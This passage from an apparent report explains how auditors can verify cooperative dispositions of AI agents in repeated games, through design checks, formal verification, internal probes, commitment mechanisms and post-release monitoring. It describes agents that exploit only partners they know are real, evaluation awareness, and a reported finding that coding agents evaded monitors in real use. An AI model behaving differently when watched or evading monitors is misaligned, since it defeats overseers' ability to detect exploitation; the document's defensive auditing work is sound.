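If the agent is a finite-state machine and the auditor can read its design, checking the design takes far less work than testing the agent from outside. To compare a 12-state machine with tit-for-tat, the auditor follows both machines at once and checks that they make the same move. There are at most 24 combinations of their states, each with two possible partner moves, so the check takes at most 48 steps. The black-box suite described earlier needed 3,072 matches to reach the same conclusion. The result covers matches of any length, and the check would also find a secret opening, because the opening is part of the design.

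Trained agents seldom come in this form. A researcher can try to extract a small machine that imitates a network, but a proof about the machine doesn't necessarily hold for the network. The developer could deploy the machine instead, so that the proof applies to the agent partners meet. If the network stays in use, the tester can check the imitation with a suite of new partners, using the machine to predict every move the network makes. If the machine predicts all the moves correctly with 299 partners drawn at random, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would make a mistake with fewer than 1 per cent of such partners. The tester should also choose some partners that lead the machine into states it rarely visits, where a poor imitation is most likely to fail.

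An auditor can check some networks without extracting anything. Suppose a deterministic network takes as input both players' moves in the last ten rounds and has no other memory. Counting the shorter histories at the start of a match, it has 1,398,101 possible inputs. At 10,000 inputs a second, the auditor can try them all in under two and a half minutes. This check again covers matches of any length. It also covers situations that the agent would never enter by choice, because the auditor feeds the inputs directly to the network. If the network takes 20 rounds as input instead, the same check takes more than four years.

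Some inputs, such as the payoffs, can take any value in a range, so trying every value is impossible, but verification software can check the whole range at once. It could, for example, try to prove that the agent always cooperates after mutual cooperation if the temptation payoff is between 4 and 6. In many networks, each internal unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The software proves the claim for every pattern that can occur, ruling out large groups of patterns together where it can. A network with 100 such units may have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so the proof can still require too much computation.

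Language models are much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody has a precise definition of fair treatment that covers them all. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* says it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues say much remains to be done before their methods apply to such networks.

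A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by having the language model write a program that plays the game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies agents that do this, and argues that regulators can audit their strategies more easily and theorem provers can check them. But a proof about one program doesn't cover the language model, which may write a different program for the next partner. An auditor can use a partner suite to have the model write programs for many different partners, and then check each program.

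### Evidence from inside a network

When a complete check is impossible, researchers can look for signs of how a network chooses its moves. A common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. If the probe can detect whether the partner defected in the last round, the network contains that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers can alter the relevant activity and see whether the next move changes.

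A result of this kind concerns a mechanism in one version of one model, and researchers can show only that it operates in the cases they tried. Such a result could still reveal a mimic that behaves well in every ordinary match, such as the agent that responds only to its own income. But a probe trained on ordinary matches can't separate income from the partner's move, so a partner suite has to supply matches in which one changes without the other.

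Imperfect internal evidence can still be valuable. Suppose a probe flags 80 per cent of agents that exploit only partners they know are real, and 5 per cent of trustworthy ones. If it doesn't flag an agent, the tester's probability that the agent is such an exploiter falls from 17 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Those alarm rates are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Researchers can train some agents to exploit partners and check how often the probe catches them, but agents that became exploitative in another way may differ internally. A probe that scored only 0.7 on the scale used for evaluation awareness would miss many cases or raise many false alarms. Duclaux and colleagues expect research on how networks work internally to help agents reason about one another, but they present this as future work.

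### Limiting what the agent can do

If something prevents an agent from exploiting its partner, the partner may not need to know the agent's disposition. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that one player can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

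One way to make such a commitment is to place software between the agent and the game. For instance, the software could block any defection against a partner that cooperated in each of the last two rounds. Another way is for the agent to put down a deposit and lose more than 2 points of it whenever it defects against a cooperating partner. Defecting would then earn the agent less than the 3 points it gets for cooperating, so a selfish agent would cooperate.

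The software is short, so an auditor could prove that it blocks every such defection. As with the uranium and its fail-safe mechanism, the proof applies to the whole installation and shows nothing about the model inside. The proof also holds only while the restriction stays in place. If the operator can switch off the software or withdraw the deposit, the partner again faces MacIntosh's problem of a disposition that the agent can drop.

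Developers could use this method today in a matrix game, because the software can identify exactly which moves are defections. Defection is harder to identify in real dealings, where software that stops an agent from cancelling an order may still let it lower the quality of the goods. Testers can look for such gaps by training an agent to exploit its partners, then running the complete installation with that agent against a partner suite. If the agent still exploits its partners, the restriction isn't tight enough.

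The ability to make binding commitments can harm an agent's partners. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom becomes disposed to carry out threats in order to enslave the other. The same mechanism can bind an agent to retaliate fairly or to carry out a threat, so an auditor needs to check what the agent has committed to as well as whether the commitment is binding.

### Monitoring after release

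Monitoring gives evidence about the agent, its surrounding software and its real partners together, but only about their past behaviour. If an operator checks a random sample of 2,995 dealings and finds no exploitation, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the exploitation rate over that period was below 0.1 per cent. Extending that figure to next month assumes that neither the agent nor its partners will change much.

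The figure also assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. An operator therefore needs to know how often the monitor misses a case, which ordinary records don't show because a missed case looks the same as a fair one. This is a practical problem, since Zhang found severe cases of coding agents evading monitors in real use.

An operator can use a partner suite to measure how often the monitor misses exploitation. The operator runs agents known to exploit partners with scripted partners, whose conduct is also known, and passes the unlabelled records to the monitor. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 exploitative matches, the operator can estimate that it catches about 90 per cent of exploitation of that kind. The test should also include fair matches, because a monitor that mistakes justified retaliation for exploitation would penalise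 an agent for reciprocating.
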